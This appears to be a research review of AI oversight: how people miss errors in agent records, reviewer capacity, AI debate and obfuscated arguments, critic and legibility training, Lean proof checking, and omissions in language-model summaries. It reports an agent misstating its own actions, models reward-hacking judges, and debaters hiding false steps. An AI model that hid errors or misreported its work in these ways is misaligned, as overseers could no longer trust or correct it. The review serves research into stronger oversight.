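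In the first study, participants called the record wordy and repetitive, and they missed small but important errors. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six cases, the agent estimated the youth price after failing to find it, and only three of the six participants noticed. As in the buried contract, the decisive fact was a small part of a long record, and nothing drew attention to it.

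Another participant ordered a pizza and some side dishes. According to the record, the agent had added three items to the basket. The participant believed this, but the basket held only two. Reading the record carefully could not have exposed the false statement.

Shorter records did not solve the problem. In the second study, participants judged finished tasks using one of three summaries. When the agent's result was wrong, they judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps and 65% of the time with a list of requirements and assumptions. People who accepted a wrong result often said the process looked reasonable. Each summary came with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain part of the gap.

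The third study used an agent based on GPT-5 and combined the list with links to the full record. Participants who spotted an error took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 with the ordinary record. But overall accuracy was 77% instead of 73%, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. Answers that are easy to read can therefore still be hard to check, and when participants wrongly accepted a result, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6 with the ordinary record.

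In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue, but do not show experimentally, that hurried approvals could feed back into training. A tired overseer approves a plan because the explanation is fluent. If the developer counts the approval as a success, training will favour plans with confident summaries and few details that invite questions. The argument also suggests that hurried evaluation won't always make answers longer. It may reward omission rather than obfuscation, as when a short plan leaves out the doubtful step.

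### Reviewers' capacity

The time available for each answer depends on how many there are. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit as

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*,

where *V* is the number of items to review, *L* is the time each one needs and *C* is the reviewers' total time. If reviewers have 40 hours a week and receive 80 reports that need half an hour each, they can just keep up. If the number of reports doubles, they must leave half unread or give each one 15 minutes.

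If the workload grows by 30% a year, hiring enough reviewers to double the hours available for review delays the point at which they fall behind by only 2.6 years. Naito presents this as a theoretical result and describes the formula as an uncalibrated hypothesis.

Several figures Naito collects suggest the pressure is real. In a study of more than two million preprints, researchers who adopted language models increased their output by 24% to 89%, depending on field and background. About one in twenty papers accepted at two computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that an AI model had probably made up, and peer reviewers had missed them.

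There is also evidence from before the spread of AI that less time makes reviewers more lenient. When patent examiners are promoted and get fewer hours for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. This evidence is indirect because patent examiners don't train language models, but the argument about training assumes that hurried evaluators behave the same way.

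There is good evidence that evaluators are often short of time and accept many wrong answers, and that the way an answer is written affects how convincing it is. There is much weaker evidence that training on their ratings makes errors harder to find. Among these studies, only Wen and colleagues trained models and then measured how many errors people missed, and their set-up gave one of the models little chance of learning to answer correctly.

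### How far the comparison with sellers holds

The lender knows which sentence it wants borrowers to miss, but a language model may not be able to detect which of its answers are wrong, so it can't reserve an obscure style for those. If it learns such a style in training, the style will probably appear in right and wrong answers alike. This makes the concealment less precise, but it also means evaluators can't treat the style as a clue that an answer is wrong. In the secret-number experiment, by contrast, long reports were suspicious because senders with high numbers rarely wrote them.

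However, models can have information about their own reliability that does not reach the reader. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, the probability that a model assigned to its own answer was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 75% to 78% of the time. For people who read the model's ordinary explanation, the figure was only 59% to 60%. Borisov and colleagues cite work by Zhang and others which found that wordy answers were often less accurate and were associated with signs of uncertainty in the model. An evaluator could therefore treat unnecessary length as a reason for suspicion.

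A borrower who signs one contract may never learn what they missed, but an AI developer sees thousands of ratings and can compare some of them with known answers. If evaluators favour longer answers, the developer can tell them not to or adjust the scores. Borisov and colleagues describe a widely used ranking of AI models whose designers removed the estimated effect of length, which brought the ranking closer to human preferences on Chatbot Arena. But such corrections work only for features that someone has thought to measure. Correcting for length would not catch invented quotations or a plausible argument with a subtle flaw. Wen and colleagues point out that developers who read a few answers to see whether their model has improved can miss the same errors as everyone else.

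For many tasks, developers can use software instead of a person to check AI answers. Software can run a program against tests or check a formal proof, and neither fatigue nor confident writing affects the result. Naito therefore excludes work that machines can verify from the argument about reviewers' capacity. The quality of the check still matters, since Wen and colleagues' model produced misleading programs after being rewarded for passing two easy tests.

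A perfect check of the final answer removes the benefit of hiding errors, but it doesn't reward clear explanations. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their question-answering model only for choosing the right answer, its accuracy improved, but its explanations were generally unconvincing and left many evaluators unsure whether to believe it.

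## Making long AI work checkable in little time

Evaluators with little time can examine only a small part of a long answer, so they need help finding the part that matters. In the buried contract example, a rival lender who had read all 200 pages could tell the borrower to look at page 140. In AI debate, a second model similarly points the evaluator to the part of the answer to check.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two models through zero-sum debates. The models argue against each other in short statements, and a person then decides which gave the most true and useful information.

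*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large change to a program. One model writes the change, and a second model claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step. The second disputes a step that relies on a software library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. The judge only has to look up the version number, not understand the whole program.

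If each exchange in a debate halves the disputed part of the argument, ten exchanges can narrow about 1,000 steps to one, and 20 can do the same for about a million. Irving and colleagues proved that such debates let a limited judge settle very complex questions, but they assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran simpler debates on unfamiliar technologies. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. For comparison, some judges instead questioned a single adviser who argued for one statement, which could be the false one. The experiments with people had 507 participants in total.

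| Judge and format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but most AI judges gained little or nothing. People gained more but were still wrong about 42% of the time after a debate. These debates were too short to narrow a dispute to one checkable step. An opponent may help mainly by exposing what a single adviser would hide. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a lone adviser caused many of the judges' mistakes by obscuring the relevant evidence.

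### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a problem in debates between people about physics questions. A dishonest debater could split an easy question into many hard parts, with an error in at least one that neither side could find. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They illustrate it with prime numbers. In a small version of their example, the question is whether 8,051 is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, without revealing what divides it. The dishonest debater says it is prime and offers three claims: no number from 2 to 29 divides it, none from 30 to 59 does, and none from 60 to 89 does. Together these claims would prove that 8,051 is prime, because any number below 8,100 that isn't prime has a divisor between 2 and 89. The third claim is false, since 8,051 is 83 × 97.

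An opponent with a calculator would soon find the 83. But if the number has 617 digits and is the product of two large primes, the quick test still works, while no publicly known method can find the divisors in a reasonable time. The opponent therefore knows that one of the claims is false but can only guess which. If it guesses right, the dishonest debater splits that claim into smaller ranges, and the opponent has to guess again.

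In an obfuscated argument, the true steps hide a false one, much as 199 harmless pages hide a fee. Because it contains a false step, the argument isn't truthful concealment. Unlike whoever hid the fee, the debater who wrote the argument may not know where the error is. The honest debater is in the same position as the derivatives buyers who suspected a trap but couldn't search for it.

Barnes and Christiano describe a general method for arguing for a desired answer, even a wrong one. The debater repeatedly picks a claim that would support the answer and has about a 50% chance of being true even if the answer is wrong, then argues for it. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is less than 0.1%. The debater can then use the false claims as support without knowing which ones are false.

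Judges can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be just as long and can also fail if one step is wrong. A dishonest opponent can claim that a sound argument must contain an error. Random checks help only when errors are common. If one step in 1,000 is false, checking 20 steps at random finds it 2% of the time, but if 100 are false, the same check finds at least one 88% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may be reliable only for arguments that are small enough to search or that fail only when many steps are wrong.

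Writing everything out for the judge doesn't solve the problem either. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of an argument that people can check may be too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system itself can check a short version.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a debate between two models, a prover and an estimator. The estimator only has to give reasonable probabilities, without having to find the error.

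1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives its own probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. If these imply a different probability for the original question, the prover gains when it predicted the direction of the change and loses when it predicted the opposite. Bigger changes mean bigger gains and losses.
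5. The prover chooses a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and the process repeats for that subclaim, with more at stake each round.
6. In the last round, a person judges a claim small enough to check directly, and that verdict replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the 617-digit number is prime and splits the possible divisors into ten ranges. The estimator has run the quick test, so it puts the chance that the number is prime at zero. It then estimates that exactly one range contains a divisor and gives each range a 10% chance. This agrees with its first estimate, so the prover gains nothing. The prover has to pick a range without knowing where the divisor is, and will usually pick one with no divisor, where the estimator's 10% is only slightly wrong. If the prover splits that range into ten, the estimator gives each part a 1% chance.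 Under the old rules, an opponent would have had to guess the right range every time, and the chance of doing that three times in a row is one in 1,000.

The main theorem has two parts. Let *d* be the number of rounds and ρ a measure of how sensitive the argument is to errors. On nearly all questions, an honest prover who can answer every subclaim earns an average of at least

1/ρ^(*d*+1),

whatever the estimator does. For any prover, honest or not, some estimator can hold the average reward to at most

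(share of questions the prover answers correctly)/ρ^(*d*+1) + a small error.

A prover that is right 60% of the time can therefore earn, on average, little more than 60% of the reward guaranteed to an honest prover. The estimator needs somewhat more computation than the prover, but much less than checking the whole argument would take.

The proof shows that such an estimator exists, but nobody could run the procedure that constructs it, because it uses the correct answers. It is still unknown whether training would produce a good estimator. The number of subclaims per round also has to be small, because raising it from five to ten multiplies the bound on the estimator's size by about 65,000.

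### The stability condition

The guarantee for honest provers holds only if the argument is stable. If each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, then

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies support, say 40 out of 60. Ten of the 40 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, 0.4 are wrong on average, so the chance of ten or more being wrong is at most 4%, and ρ is 4. In a chain of 40 steps that must all be right, a 1% chance of error per step can make the chance of failure as high as 40%, so ρ is 40.

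A low ρ also reduces the number of training debates needed before the rewards become informative, which grows roughly as ρ^*d*. With three rounds, that number is around eight if ρ is 2 and around 1,000 if ρ is 10.

The method rejects some sound arguments. If every short way of splitting up a correct argument is unstable, the estimator can defeat it by giving many of the subclaims slightly low probabilities. The honest prover then loses even when both models know that its answer is right. This is most likely to happen with mathematical proofs, since one wrong step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the method can't distinguish such an argument from a false one of the same shape.

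An earlier version of the paper defined stability using the conditional probability of each subclaim given the others, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. These probabilities can differ greatly. For example, each of the ten ranges has a 10% chance of containing the divisor, but once nine are ruled out, the last has a 100% chance.

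The sound arguments that pass this test resemble the robust ones Barnes and Christiano already thought debate might handle. The main advance is that debaters can no longer win with obfuscated arguments.

### Models that criticise other models

A simpler approach is to add one critique before the judge decides. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In one version the judge saw only the solution, and in the other it also saw a critique written by the model being trained, which received a higher reward as critic when the judge rejected the solution.

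Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without the critic and 74.7% with it. A model rewarded for matching the known answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on known answers. The critic mattered more after the peak, when it kept accuracy from falling far. Without it, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. On tasks without known answers, developers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they can't stop training there.

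The critic could also mislead the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but left the critic too little room to explain some objections properly. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and others, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to persuade the judge with spurious objections.

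It is unclear how well criticism will work on more capable models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that larger models are better critics but also write answers that are harder to criticise. It cites another study of four oversight games, in which every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger relative to its overseer.

### Training models to be legible

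Developers can also reward a model for writing answers that are easy to check. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a smaller model could verify. They also trained it to write wrong solutions that would fool the smaller model, which then learned to catch them. As training went on, people with limited time judged the honest solutions more accurately.

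A model trained to be both right and easy to check can end up less accurate than one trained only to be right. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid it by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution in a form that is easier to check. Training the second model can't make the first less accurate. The rewritten solutions seemed more legible, but the study did not measure whether people found errors in them faster.

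### Machine-checked proof

Prover-estimator debate is poorly suited to long arguments in which every step must hold, but software can check such arguments if someone writes them in a formal language. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a program called the kernel checks every step. A person who trusts the kernel can skip the proof and read only the statement it proves.

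The largest example is the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced a Lean version of 43.1 million lines in 24 days. The work uncovered many small mistakes in the published proof and 34 more significant problems. The most serious concerned a key step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The theorem is true, but its published proof was wrong, as Cook explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026).

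Reading only the statement can still be a lot of work. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what Axiom's statement means. At a minute per line, someone could read them in about 93 hours, while all 43.1 million lines would take about 360 years of full-time work. As of mid-November, the post's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a mistake in one would probably have made the statement false.

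The Xena post shows how easily a statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean uses the natural numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The kernel would reject any proof of this version, but it would accept a correct proof of a true statement that is weaker than readers think. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of its new theorems, and for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but readers might assume so when a paper comes with Lean code. *The Footprint Moved*, on the website Artificial Wasteland, reports a similar problem in an audit of the site's own 26 Lean files. Six checkers accepted all the files, but thirteen statements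 on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

The checker can also be wrong. In July 2026, a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, passed both Lean's kernel and an outdated version of an independent checker. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that it exploited unrelated bugs in the two programs. Lean's developers had a fix for the kernel bug ready an hour after receiving the report. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, including one with a proof that it is consistent (de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that mathematicians used that checker on the Riemann proof, and that there is no known case of an AI agent exploiting a bug in Lean without being asked to.

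Machines can only check claims that someone can state exactly. Kenton and colleagues list tasks for which developers have no correct answers to check against, including summaries of long documents, open-ended research and choices between competing values. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for the parts that rest on uncertain evidence. In a report on a new drug, software could confirm that the statistics follow from the trial data, but people would still have to judge whether the trial's patients were similar enough to those who will take the drug.

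## Summaries written by language models, and what they leave out

People have to read the material before they can make a judgement like that, and a language model can now do much of the reading for them. It can reduce the 200-page contract to a half-page summary that includes the buried $400 fee. A borrower who would have needed seven hours to read the contract then learns about the fee in under a minute. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an ordinary summary of a company filing cost about two cents. When summaries are this cheap, a lender gains nothing by adding 199 harmless pages, provided that the summary includes the fee.

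### An early test on company filings

In *Bloated Disclosures*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to summarise 1,790 management discussions of the year's results from annual reports and 8,537 transcripts of earnings calls, all from American companies between 2009 and 2020. They set no limit on the length of the summaries. The average management discussion shrank from 17,901 words to 3,779.

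They call the share of a document that the summary removes its bloat:

Bloat = (*n* − *n**)/*n*,

where *n* is the length of the original and *n** the length of the summary. Bloat averaged 0.75 for management discussions and 0.69 for earnings calls. It was higher when a company made a loss or when its share price fell on the news, which fits the theory that managers pad bad news.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the summaries kept what mattered by counting positive and negative words to score the tone of each text, then comparing that tone with the share price over the next two days. For earnings calls, a statistical model that used the summary's tone explained 14.1% of the variation in price movements, compared with 7.3% for one that used the original's tone. The tone of management discussions hardly predicted prices, but the tone of their summaries did.

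This is good evidence that the summaries captured the general message, but weaker evidence that they kept individual facts, because a summary can have the right tone and still omit a lawsuit. The bloat measure also treats anything the model removes as dispensable. When Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 classify the cuts in 20 management discussions, it labeled about a third as standard wording, 18% as repetition and 13% as "excessive details". A model could easily cut a $400 fee on page 140 as an excessive detail.

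### A new place for a fact to disappear

When a lender discloses a fee but buries it in the contract, a language model's summary can omit the fee or wrongly state that there are none. If the summary omits it, a borrower who reads nothing else is in the same position as one whose contract never mentions the fee, and even careful reading of the summary won't reveal it. If the summary states that there are no fees, the borrower is misinformed even though the contract is accurate.

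The borrower could still open the contract, but a fluent half-page summary gives them little reason to. They also can't tell from the summary what it leaves out, whereas if they had given up on the contract after ten pages, they would know that 190 remained unread.

The problem grows when borrowers share a summarizer. If they each read different pages, one of them may find the fee and complain or warn the others. If they all rely on the same summarizer and it tends to skip that kind of fee, perhaps none of them will find it.

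The summarizer's owner may also have its own interests. A lender could offer summaries of its contracts in its own app, and a comparison website could earn commission on the loans it summarizes. Deliberate bias would be hard to tell from ordinary differences between models. Lee and colleagues found that some models' summaries made companies look worse than the original documents did and others made them look better, apparently without anyone intending it.

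### What current models drop

Lee and colleagues used 300 management discussions from quarterly reports and 297 earnings calls, all from large American companies in 2025. Two AI models used each document to rate the prospects of the company's shares as good, neutral or bad, then did so again using a summary about 4% as long.

| What the models read the second time | Changed judgements, management discussions | Changed judgements, earnings calls |
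|---|---|---|
| The original again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| An ordinary summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| A summary written with instructions to keep caveats and comparisons | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| The better of two such summaries, after a check against the original | 19.5% | 19.9% |

The ordinary summaries mostly kept the headline results and dropped the facts that qualified them. Caveats, comparisons and similar context made up 25% of the facts in the management discussions but only 9% of those in the summaries. When Lee and colleagues added the missing context back, 37% of the changed judgements reverted, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number of random or routine facts.

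This experiment measured the judgements of models rather than investors, and a changed judgement isn't necessarily worse. But Lee and colleagues also tested the summaries in a commercial system that forecasts share returns. Its forecasts were about 12% less accurate with ordinary summaries than with the original documents, and about 8% more accurate with the checked ones. A checked summary can therefore be more useful to forecasting software than the full text.

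Summaries of scientific papers lose qualifications too. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether a result about the people in a study became a claim about people in general, the past tense became the present, or a finding became a recommendation. One abstract reported that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them.

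Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The table shows how many more of the summaries did.

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11 | +4 |
| DeepSeek | +26 | +67 |
| ChatGPT-4o | +45 | +60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +69 | +73 |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models more likely to draw overly broad conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why, but they suggest that training on human ratings may generally favour confident, widely applicable statements. For 100 medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those experts wrote for a medical digest.

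Some of these changes are minor, since a switch to the present tense may mislead nobody, and some broad conclusions may be justified. The models also date from early 2025 or before. But the pattern matches what Lee and colleagues found with newer models, and it matters for the loan because "5% interest" is the headline and the fee is a qualification.

Models miss facts even when someone tells them what to look for. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat older specialised software on most tasks involving privacy policies. But when the two models labelled which data companies collect and share, they found only about 71% of what human experts had labelled. The experts disagreed with each other about as much, so not all of the missing 29% were mistakes.

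In medicine, omission may be the most common error. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three human audits of AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a recording of the consultation. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of the scribes' errors.

A fact's position in a document seems to matter less than it used to. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the answer to a question in one of 20 documents and varied which one. GPT-5.2's accuracy in English varied by only 2.1 percentage points across positions, compared with 6.8 for the smallest model. But these models were given a question to guide them, while a summarizer has to select what is important without one. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports that summaries resembled the beginning of a text slightly more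 than the middle or end. When a model summarizes several texts, their order can matter too. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes a study by Olabisi and Agrawal in which summaries of tweets could favour whichever dialect group came first.

If a current model leaves a fee on page 140 out of its summary, the reason is probably more often that the fee looks like a minor detail than that it appears so late in the document.

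### Writing for machine readers

Companies began adapting to software long before it could write summaries. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that automated downloads of American company reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published a list of words for measuring the tone of financial documents. Cao and colleagues found that companies whose reports were often read by software then began to avoid the list's negative words, compared with words that only general dictionaries count as negative. The effect was stronger at companies that needed outside finance or faced less risk of lawsuits.

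A company can avoid a word on the list and still state the fact, so a human reader may learn as much as before while software scores the report as more positive. Kim and colleagues measured tone with the same list, so the tone of the original documents may have predicted share prices poorly partly because managers had learned to avoid those words.

Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, looked for a similar change on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers. They used Xu and colleagues' measure of usable information, which gives the same text different scores for different readers. GPT-5-mini decided whether to select or pass over each product, and the researchers measured how much the listing helped another model predict that decision, up to a maximum of 1 bit.

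Listings from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 provided 0.645 bits, and later ones provided 0.143 bits more. For people, later listings provided an estimated 0.015 bits less, a difference that could be due to chance. Sellers using AI to write listings doesn't seem to explain the increase, because rewriting old listings with GPT-5-mini added only 0.018 bits. Drug descriptions, which follow standard templates, showed no change over the same period.

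The study can't prove that ChatGPT caused the change or that sellers intended it, since some may just have copied successful competitors. More usable information in a listing means that the model's decision is easier to predict, but the decision may be to reject the product.

Both studies suggest that writers change their text to suit machine readers, and the Etsy study suggests that people may not notice. Neither study found a sender hiding a fact from a summarizer, and Etsy listings, if anything, became clearer to machines. A lender could do the reverse and word a fee so that a careful person would understand it but a summarizer would tend to leave it out.

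Documents can also contain hidden instructions to the software that reads them. Frey and Ethayarajh treat these separately because the instructions act on the model directly. Using them is closer to tampering with the summarizer than to disclosing facts obscurely.

### When lenders learn what the summarizer skips

Suppose half of all lenders charge a hidden $400 fee. A borrower who reads ten random pages of the contract finds it 5% of the time, and a borrower who reads a language model's summary finds it 90% of the time. Lenders then learn to word the fee so that it appears in only 2% of summaries.

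| How the borrower checks | Chance of finding the fee | Chance that there is a fee when the borrower has found none |
|---|---|---|
| Reads ten pages | 5% | 49% |
| Reads a summary before lenders adapt | 90% | 9% |
| Reads a summary after lenders adapt | 2% | 49% |

The summary remains useful as long as some lenders have not adapted. Until about 97% of the lenders with hidden fees have changed their wording, borrowers who rely on the summary find more fees than those who read ten pages.

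The greater danger is misplaced confidence. Borrowers who have read ten pages know that they have learned little, but those who remember how good the summaries used to be will still think the chance of a fee is only 9%, when it is 49%. They may stop comparing lenders or setting money aside for surprises.

The more borrowers use a summarizer, the more a lender gains by rewording its contract so that summaries omit the fee. With few users, the gain is small. If only borrowers who miss the fee end up paying it, the fee brings in an average of $40 per borrower when summaries work well and $392 when they don't.

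Adapting could also take little effort, because a lender can run its drafts through the same summarizer as its customers. If each draft has an independent 10% chance of producing a summary without the fee, a lender who tries 22 drafts has a 90% chance of finding at least one that does. This is less reliable if summaries vary from one run to the next or the summarizer changes often. Lenders could also adapt unknowingly. If contracts earn more when summarizers happen to leave out their fees, other lenders may copy the wording.

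### Ways to catch an omission

Many summaries link each statement to the passage it came from. A borrower can follow a link to page 140 and confirm a $400 fee in seconds. These links make invented or distorted statements easier to catch, but they don't show readers which facts the summary left out.

Asking a model questions works better against omissions than relying on its summary. A borrower who asks "What will I pay besides interest, and on which page does it say so?" no longer depends on the model to select what is important. In *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way*, Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2025) gave 22 people a browser extension that combined an overview of a website's privacy policy with a chat for further questions. The extension made them more aware of privacy issues, though they had trouble deciding whether to trust it. People also need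 to know what to ask, and a myopic borrower who hasn't thought of fees won't ask about them.

A second summarizer helps if it misses different things from the first. Two summarizers that each miss the fee in 10% of contracts would both miss it in only 1% if their mistakes were independent. But if 5% of contracts hide the fee well enough that both miss it, the joint miss rate is at least 5%. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, summaries of the same document by different models led to the same judgement about 75% of the time, so one model could sometimes correct another. Merging summaries from two models reduced the share of changed judgements about management discussions from 31.5% to 25.6%. Instructing a single model to keep the caveats reduced that share by more.

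Software can also check a summary against its source for missing facts, but a general request to do so works badly. Fox and colleagues took accurate medical notes and either removed a fact or added or altered one. They then had AI models score the original and changed versions against the transcript of the consultation. Across eight ways of setting up the task, the models gave the changed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when it contained an added or altered fact. When a fact was missing, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Fox and colleagues attribute this to an omission leaving no text for the model to point to. In *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test based on Korean court cases, a model similarly accepted a summary that had the right outcome but lacked essential legal reasoning.

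The models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. One version of this method still flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones. If it worked equally well on loan summaries, it would reduce the share that omit the fee from 10% to about 6%.

Lin, Welch and colleagues (*OmitEHR*, 2026) trained a model on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were common. The model predicts which sentences in a patient's record belong in a summary and flags those that are missing, in under 20 seconds and for 3 to 13 cents. The method needs a large supply of summaries by competent people who had no reason to hide anything. Loan contracts may have no such supply, and a lender could invent a kind of fee that the older summaries never mentioned.

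The listing method suggests a simpler safeguard for contracts. The model could answer a fixed set of questions about charges, much like the lines of a prescribed summary box, and would have to report either a fee or that it found none. "No fee found" may be wrong, but the borrower can see it and ask the lender to confirm it. A summary that never mentions fees wouldn't prompt that question.

None of these methods can recover a fact that the original document leaves out. In an example from *AuditFraudBench* (2026), a model read a passage from the annual report of MQ Associates, a company that had overstated its revenue. The model judged the passage not misleading because it found no clear false statement or omission.
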